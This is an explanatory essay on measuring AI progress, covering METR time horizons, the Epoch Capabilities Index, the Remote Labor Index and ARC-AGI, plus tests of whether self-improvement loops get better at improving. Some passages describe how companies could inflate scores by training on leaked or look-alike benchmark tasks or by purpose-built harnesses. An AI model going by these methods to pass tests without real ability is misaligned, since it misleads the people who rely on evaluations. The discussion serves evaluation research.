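Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two professionals would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be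 distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short ones.

A tenfold increase in task length, measured in human time, is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI systems had nearly as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

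In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The 16-hour limit therefore came from the old tasks rather than the models.

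### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

METR has to time people on every task. The research group Epoch AI avoids this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many existing benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counted 37 of them in spring 2026. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because no model has been run on every benchmark and 60% on a hard one can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one.

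The index uses item-response theory, the kind of statistics that lets exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. If a model has capability $C$ and a benchmark has difficulty $D$, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

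Suppose $a = 0.1$ for two benchmarks. On the easy one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y 20 points above X. On the hard one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, which puts Z 20 points above Y. Z is therefore 40 points above X, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. With dozens of benchmarks, these comparisons won't agree perfectly, so the index uses the values that best fit all the scores.

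Only differences in capability between models are meaningful, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

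The effect of an extra point on a score depends on the test. On a benchmark with $a = 0.1$, an extra point raises a score of 50% to about 52.5%, but a score of 95.3% only to about 95.7%. A nearly saturated benchmark barely distinguishes two strong models, so the index needs a supply of harder benchmarks.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch's index can draw on many more tests than METR's horizon because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside them, but this makes the result harder to interpret. The index also misses whatever its benchmarks leave out. Like METR's horizon, it shows faster progress from early 2024, but in a separate analysis Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found a speedup mostly covered programming and mathematics.

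### Goals closer to paid work

A more practical goal is to do work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often graders consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

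That is a very large improvement for 13 months, on work that nobody designed to be easy for AI. Part of it may come from extra computation, since "high effort" means that the model used more of it on each project. A client who used Fable 5.2 for every project would still get work below a professional's standard on almost 59% of them, and would have to check all the work to find out which.

Epoch set a stricter standard by testing models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing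 ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A 17-point gap between two models that tie on the index means that the benchmarks did not measure something that mattered to Epoch. Epoch is only one organisation, and a law firm or a games studio might rank the two models differently. But the listed faults matter in any AI research, because a researcher who misses the key finding will choose the wrong next experiment.

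### Why the two kinds of test disagree

METR's tasks are self-contained, so that agents and hired professionals can start without any background. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well might need far less time, and the test excludes tasks that only such a person could do.

Automatic scoring also passes work that people would reject. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. If the same were true at every task length, an agent would have no 50% horizon, because it would produce acceptable work at most half the time even on the shortest tasks. METR cautions that the agents might have done better with more careful prompting or with the human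 feedback that a programmer would normally get.

Long projects also have more ways to fail. If a freelance job has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all of them right only 36% of the time. A client may reject an animation for one bad scene. Training adds to the difference between benchmark scores and results on these projects, because models practise on checkable problems, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark.

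Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared these with the companies' figures. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, since the conversion extends METR's scale beyond the task lengths METR could measure reliably. But the shorter horizons inside the companies fit METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

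A gap in level could close later if both kinds of ability grow at the same rate. Naam argues that they grow at different rates, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. But the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, so it isn't clear that practical ability is falling further behind. METR's November update has the most worrying results on AI research for anyone expecting rapid self-improvement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

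### Leaked answers and convenient tasks

Another weakness of a fixed goal is that people and models can learn what it is. If a test's questions and answers appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember a solution that it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a tenth of the tasks at every length had leaked into the training data of the agent with the 256-minute horizon, and it now solved all of those. Its measured horizon would rise to nearly six hours, which would look like two months of improvement at METR's current rate of progress. If the leaked share were the same for every model, it would raise all the horizons without changing the trend much, but a growing share would make progress look faster than it was.

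METR keeps many of its tasks private and, for open models, looks for a hosting company that won't store them. But an AI company can prepare for a test without having the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection whose published paper describes the topic of every task. Only 14 of the tasks behind the chart were between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, and most tasks of that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. An AI company could write or buy practice problems on those topics. Its model would improve at them, but its time horizon would then overstate its ability at other work.

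Even without leaks or targeted training, a test's result depends on which tasks its designers choose. METR found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. Designers tend to leave out work that is hard to judge, such as choosing a research direction, because it might take a year to find out who was right. Adding more programming problems gives a more precise estimate of a model's programming ability but no information about the omitted work. To cover that work, testers have to pay experts to grade it, accept some disagreement between them and use far fewer tasks.

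## Testing whether a system has acquired new capabilities

A higher score on a fixed goal doesn't always mean that a system can do something new. It may be doing the same things more reliably, using more computation, or repeating answers from its training data. To show that a capability is new, testers need evidence that the old system couldn't do the task with any reasonable amount of computation, that the new system didn't train on near copies of the task, and that it succeeds on new variants.

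Nobody can prove that a system would never succeed at a task, but repeated failures put a likely upper limit on its chance of success per attempt. A system with a 1% chance per attempt would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 straight failures make a chance that high unlikely. That test is long enough for someone who would pay for at most 20 attempts. A company that can run a million attempts and use a program to recognise the right answer needs a much longer test, because even a 1-in-100,000 chance per attempt would almost certainly produce a success.

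### Ruling out the other explanations

Testers can separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. They start with both systems in their ordinary set-up. Then they build the best prompt and harness they can for each system, including the old one, since a clumsy harness can hide an ability that was there all along. Next they raise the computation for both. Finally, they write fresh variants of the tasks after both models have finished training, and repeat the test on those. Suppose the results on 100 tasks look like this:

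| Condition | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks, ordinary set-up | 5% | 70% |
| Public tasks, best harness | 25% | 75% |
| Public tasks, best harness, 100 times the computation | 40% | 78% |
| Fresh variants, best harness, 100 times the computation | 38% | 45% |

The headline gain is 65 points, but a better harness and more computation raise the old system's score from 5% to 40% without a new model. With the same harness and computation, the new system still leads by 38 points. On the fresh variants its lead shrinks to 7 points, which suggests that it had memorised many of the public tasks or very similar ones. With only 100 tasks, a 7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

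How far the variants depart from the original puzzles also matters. Swapping the colours in a puzzle can expose a system that memorised the answer, while combining two familiar rules in an unfamiliar way can expose one that memorised the method. Testing people on the variants shows whether the difficulty has changed. If people who solved the originals fail the variants, the variants are harder, and a drop in the AI's score is no longer a sign of memorisation.

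### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known attempt to build such controls into a benchmark is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet started in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the earlier versions. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and people take about 30 seconds on each. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) combines several rules in one task, and people need about five minutes.

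Every ARC-AGI task is different and the official test tasks are secret, which was meant to make memorisation useless. For years this seemed to work. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a brute-force search, and the prize-winning score in 2024 was 53.5%. The winning score then fell to 24% in 2025 with the switch to ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

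The Foundation thinks that leading models have got around these precautions, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that training helped.

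Even without access to ARC's secret tasks, a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This self-improvement loop has a clear target and could raise the score a great deal without making the model better at learning anything unlike an ARC puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The system prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what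 the player has learned.

The Foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. To check that two games weren't too alike, the designers asked whether a program less than half the combined length of two separate solutions could solve both. They also aimed for levels that random play would win at most once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels. ARC Prize had learned from a 2025 preview that an agent could beat some of the early games by searching at random.

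ARC Prize uses the phrase "goal acquisition" for the ability to discover goals. Its *ARC-AGI-3* preview page lists this among the abilities that interactive games can test, along with exploration and memory, and ARC Prize (2025) repeats the phrase in a post about the preview. The paper on the finished benchmark calls the same ability "goal-setting" and defines it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions.

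A more recent post by ARC Prize goes further, saying that the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". They do reward setting intermediate goals, such as finding out what a switch does. But the designer has decided what counts as winning, and a player gets no credit for pursuing a different ending. The games therefore can't show whether a system chooses worthwhile goals of its own.

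### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the AI took to finish it, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1.15. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks those who finished the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. Later levels count for more, with level 5 having five times the weight of level 1. An AI might play a five-level game like this:

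| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 56% |
| 5 | 40 | didn't finish | 0% |

The weighted average is 38%, even though the AI finished four of the five levels. Squaring heavily penalizes extra actions, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level scores 1% on it.

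The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. For example, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that six of ten players completed all seven levels of the public game vc33 and one completed none. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, the same score an AI would get by finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline.

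The baseline was even stricter at launch. The Decoder reported that it was the second-best of ten players, and objected that people and machines weren't on the same scale. The current rule uses the middle player instead. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the middle one took 14, an AI that took 20 would now score 49% instead of 25%.

A bigger limitation is that only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. Action efficiency therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computation or prior knowledge it uses, which are also part of skill-acquisition efficiency. ARC Prize separately reports the cost of each run, which is a fairly good measure of computation, but nobody outside the AI companies can measure the prior knowledge.

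### From under 1% to over 80% in nine months

These are scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
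| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two harnesses exist because of a dispute last summer. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. With these changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

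The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness containing knowledge about the benchmark is not. ARC Prize now reports results with both a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

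*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is right about the last 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, but Astra got the first 62 with the standard harness, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. More computation doesn't explain the last 37 points either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at the same reasoning setting, where the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The adapter only helps the model remember what it has worked out, so it doesn't supply the solution.

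Purpose-built harnesses can raise scores sharply, but not on every game. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The model could evidently already play the first game with the right help, so its 0% there was a poor measure of its ability. NVIDIA (2026) later reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but on the public games. The Foundation refuses to count such results, and has released a program that gets 100% on the public games just by replaying people's moves.

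The ARC-AGI-3 results meet some of the criteria for a new capability better than others. The newest models also succeed on hidden games that differ from the public ones, which is strong evidence of real learning. The evidence about the older models is weaker, because a better harness would have raised their scores too. But a better harness seems unlikely to account for the whole change. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 0.5% for both models, and keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning raised its score about threefold.

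It is still unclear whether companies trained their models on thousands of similar games after March. The first scores on a new kind of test are informative because nobody has had time to prepare for it. The next such test is ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the Foundation hopes to launch in early 2027. It will measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas.

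### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics offer a different way to control for memorisation. A model can't have read a solution that nobody has found, although it may turn up a forgotten paper that had already solved a problem believed to be open.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers cited two results as signs that AI can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. One is the proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The other is OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. The organisers say that such work draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including goal acquisition.

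The comparison between playing ARC-AGI-3 and trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis is weak for goal acquisition, because a player has to discover what counts as winning, while a mathematician already knows what to prove. The comparison is fair for intermediate goals, since a long proof requires choosing them, such as which lemma to try next.

Some results are much easier to check than others. Earlier in 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that take several numbers and return as many. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. A student with algebra software can check the counterexample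 by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Checking a long proof requires specialists to go through every step, or someone to write the proof in a formal language that a program can check.

A correct proof shows that the system, with whatever help it had, could reach a very difficult goal, but not that the previous model would have failed. Testing that would require giving both models the same problems and budget, and counting failures as well as successes. Still, the change since April 2025 is hard to explain without some gain in capability. Back then, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why language models, which had memorised nearly every known fact, hadn't made a single discovery.

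### Has discovery sped up?

Headlines about individual discoveries are weak evidence of the overall rate. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR used public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace changed around January. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

Cybersecurity shows by far the clearest change. These are the numbers of software vulnerabilities disclosed:

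| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual pace against 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

Vulnerabilities credited to AI account for much of the rise at cURL and OpenSSL but little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. People may have used AI there without saying so, or they may have searched harder with older tools because they feared AI attacks. Many of the additional vulnerabilities are minor. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly, although these lists can lag behind discovery by months or years.

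METR thinks that mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but finds the change hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on one preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure their quality. Fixed lists of open problems are a better guide. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list, or just under two a year. Since Green last revised the list in December 2025, there have been three more results, two of them with AI. An increase from about two a year to three in most of a year is weak evidence by itself. METR's data also end before the Riemann proof, so they can't show how much the pace changed in the autumn.

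Algorithms are the most relevant to self-improvement, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of algorithmic progress. One is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI has contributed five improvements to it, but they account for a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and none of that gain is credited to AI.

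METR was puzzled by this, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI method beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that AI companies have good reasons to keep training improvements secret, so the most important ones may not be public. Another is that a large gain in one component can be a small gain overall. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of code in Gemini's training by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

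METR also suggests that people may be spending more on finding vulnerabilities than on other problems. The rate of discovery depends on effort as well as capability, so running ten times as many copies of last year's model could raise it without any new capability. Progress may also look fastest where results are easy to check, such as whether a program crashes or whether a number is smaller than the previous record.

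People set the goals in these results. In Anthropic's account of an earlier result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, which METR quotes, a staff member with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude needed no expert guidance, but mathematicians had spent more than a century establishing that the problem was worth attempting. METR notes that expertise can also be hidden in how a model is trained and how its solutions are checked. To test whether AI can choose goals well, researchers could have models propose research questions, mix these with questions from experts, and see years later which had proved fruitful.

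### Learning that persists

A system that masters a new game and forgets it the next day has shown that it can learn, but it hasn't kept a new capability. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so they can keep what they learn only as text, files or code that the harness feeds back to them. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score under the official harness shows how much performance depends on this feedback, even within a single game.

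Several of the methods that did well on ARC-AGI work on one task at a time. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the "refinement loop" as the main theme of that year's competition. A refinement loop improves the answer to one task over many rounds, then starts again on the next. Winning teams in 2024 and 2025 also used test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights during the test.

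More recent agents keep better records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The agent uses an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, with no training on the test games. Frieder built the system for this competition, so the score isn't comparable with that of a general-purpose model. Another entry, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, won first place for a paper on giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

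In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent that can, at each step, either act in the game or revise its stored memories, its skills (small programs it can rerun) and the specialised helper agents it calls on. These revisions resemble the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own harness, except that the agent makes them while doing the task.

Experience can also change the weights in Frieder's system, but more slowly. The software records the agent's attempts, and Frieder used such recordings to train new weights for some of the entries. People still decide when to train and what to train on.

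ARC-AGI-3 isn't well suited to measuring lasting learning, because its designers made the games as different from each other as they could. Notes on one game are of little use in the next, apart from general habits such as testing every control first. A better test would give an agent 20 related jobs and let it keep its files, then give 20 new jobs of the same kind to both that agent and a fresh copy with no files. The difference between their results would show the benefit of experience. Repeating some of the first 20 jobs a month later would show whether new lessons had displaced old ones. The testers would also have to count the time spent reading files, since an agent that searches through a year of notes before every action could be slower than one that starts from nothing.

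## Testing whether a loop improves its own ability to improve

An agent that keeps what it learns gets better at its work, but it may be no better at producing the next improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design, the Gödel machine, that would address this before every change to its code. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and the utility it should maximise. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. That utility depends on everything the machine does afterwards, so the proof would also account for the effect on later rewrites.

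Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such proofs are generally impractical. Nobody can prove how a language model with billions of weights will respond to a reworded prompt, or what problems it will meet next month. Testing changes instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, made it possible to build self-improving systems. But a test score covers much less than a proof would, because it only measures how well the new system does its tasks today. Its ability to design a good successor has to be tested separately.

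### Giving the old and new improvers the same job

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this test a swap test. It has five steps:

1. Researchers save the improver as it was before the loop ran and as it was afterwards.
2. They give each improver an identical copy of the same starting system to work on.
3. Both improvers get the same budget of money, tokens or computing time.
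4. The researchers score the two resulting systems on hidden tasks, which played no part in choosing any of the changes.
5. They repeat all of this several times, because one lucky change can decide a single run.

Let $G(I, S, B)$ be the average gain on the hidden tasks when improver $I$ spends budget $B$ on system $S$. The loop has become better at improving $S$ if

$$G(I_{\text{new}}, S, B) > G(I_{\text{old}}, S, B)$$

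Suppose three loops each raise a coding agent's score from 40% to 70% over five rounds. Researchers then give each loop's original and final improvers $1,000 to spend on a fresh copy of the 40% agent:

| Loop | Score inside the loop | Gain by original improver | Gain by final improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% to 70% | 12 points | 18 points |
| B | 40% to 70% | 12 points | 12 points |
| C | 40% to 70% | 12 points | 7 points |

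Only loop A became better at improving. Loop B produced a much better coding agent because each round started from the previous round's result, but its improver ended exactly as good as it began. Loop C's improver got worse, perhaps because it accumulated advice that suits only strong agents. The scores inside all three loops were the same.

Shrinking gains can also make an improver look worse than it is, because the easy fixes run out first. If a loop starts with an agent that scores 40% and gains 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2 points in successive rounds, the agent already scores 68% before the last round. A better improver may well add fewer points to that agent than a worse one added to the 40% agent.

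Researchers comparing an old improver with a new one have to start both from identical systems, not just systems with equal scores. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver can raise the first by 10 points and the second by 80, perhaps because the second needs only a small repair. If researchers test the old improver on the first system and the new improver on the second, the new one will look 70 points better even though the two improvers are equally good.

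### Controls for spending, luck and narrow skills

Even if the new improver wins, the loop may not have been the best use of the money. Suppose loop A's five rounds cost $5,000. Researchers should also give the original improver $5,000 and keep it fixed. If that run reaches 67%, letting the improver change added only 3 of loop A's 30 points. This frozen-improver control measures how much recursion adds over a whole run. It can't replace the swap test, because after the first round the improvers in the two runs are working on different systems.

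*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a control in which the new improver runs without the knowledge it gathered during earlier repairs. If its advantage disappears, the advantage came from that knowledge rather than from a better method. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) accounts for human help by treating any change that the experimenters make to the procedure between runs as design work, not self-improvement.

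A single swap test covers only one step, so showing that improvements compound requires several tests. Suppose four successive improvers raise an agent's score by 12, 15, 16.5 and 17.25 points from the same starting point. Each one beats its predecessor, but the advantage halves every time, and if that pattern continues the gain will never reach 18 points. The tests should also include unfamiliar kinds of work, because an improver that has only worked on coding agents may have learned tricks that don't help it improve a weather-forecasting agent.

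A loop can appear to make progress through luck alone. Chen and colleagues analyse a loop in which no proposed change makes any difference and the scores contain random errors. The loop keeps a proposal whenever it gets the highest score so far. After 99 proposals, it will have kept 4.2 of them on average. If the scores typically vary by one point, the measured gain will be about 2.5 points.

Few studies run the full experiment. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 gave the old and new improvers identical starting systems and equal budgets. Only 20 of the 90 ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results outside the loop.

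### Two early systems

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, the program that revised its own rules of thumb, had some success before it stalled. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of the field, recounts that Eurisko designed fleets for a national championship in a space war game, simulating battles and changing its strategy after defeats. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the game's rules. The wins show that Eurisko kept useful improvements, but not that its later rules of thumb were better at producing new ones.

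Zelikman and colleagues tested this directly with the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one that scores highest. They ran STOP on its own code, then compared the original and rewritten versions on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the rewritten version was better when it used GPT-4, but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Rewriting the improvement program may help only if the model is capable enough.

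### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on coding tasks from 20.0% to 50.0% by rewriting its own harness. When the agent doing the rewriting stayed fixed, the score reached only 39.0%, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese overview of such experiments. Letting that agent change therefore added 11 of the 30 points, which is fairly good evidence that better coding agents were also better at rewriting coding agents.

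The ability to improve doesn't seem to carry over to other work. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took agents that a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved for reviewing papers and training simulated robots. They froze the agents and gave them 50 attempts to produce a better grader of Olympiad maths solutions. Both these agents and one that had never been through the loop achieved almost nothing.

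The same researchers then built "hyperagents", programs with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The rules for choosing which agents to modify and for scoring them stayed fixed in the main experiments. Over 100 rounds, median accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0% to 71% on held-out papers, but stayed at 0% when the meta agent was frozen. On a robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 when the meta agent was frozen. Hyperagents from these runs could also produce much better maths graders within 50 attempts.

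The scores of 0% make this result look more impressive than it is. The first agent scored 0% on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Chen and colleagues also declined to count the maths experiment as a swap test, because the evolved task agent moved to the new job along with the meta agent. But the November version of the *Hyperagents* paper reports a further test in which the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. That test answers most of the objection and makes the work one of the better pieces of evidence that a loop can learn to improve things in general. The researchers don't claim that the process speeds itself up.

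### Loops that leave the way of learning alone

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up part of Gemini's training, writes and tests programs. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes more carefully considered ones. An automatic evaluator runs each program, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which ones to build on. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a real loop. But if the company used the 1% saving in training time to train Gemini further, it would get only about 1% more training. The saving doesn't show that the next Gemini model proposes better changes.

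R-Zero changes a model's weights without using any problems written by people. It trains two copies of the same model, a challenger that invents problems and a solver that answers them. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that a model with 4 billion weights gained 6.5 points on maths and 7.5 on general reasoning. After a few rounds, the answer keys got worse and the scores fell. People designed the training method and it never changed, so the loop improved the model but not the method used to improve it.

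### AIDE²

The startup Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026, and Srikanth and colleagues describe it in full. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The inner agent works on machine-learning, algorithm and harness-design tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each. It sees a public score while it works, but a private score on held-out data determines whether the outer agent's rewrite is kept.

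In eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals. Seven were accepted, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies instead of always refining the current best solution. It also summarises its history, which made its typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

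The seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence of a steady trend, because two further runs produced only two and four. The average of the three runs is 4.3, about what luck alone would produce in 99 proposals. The better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that had no influence on the loop, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the loop.

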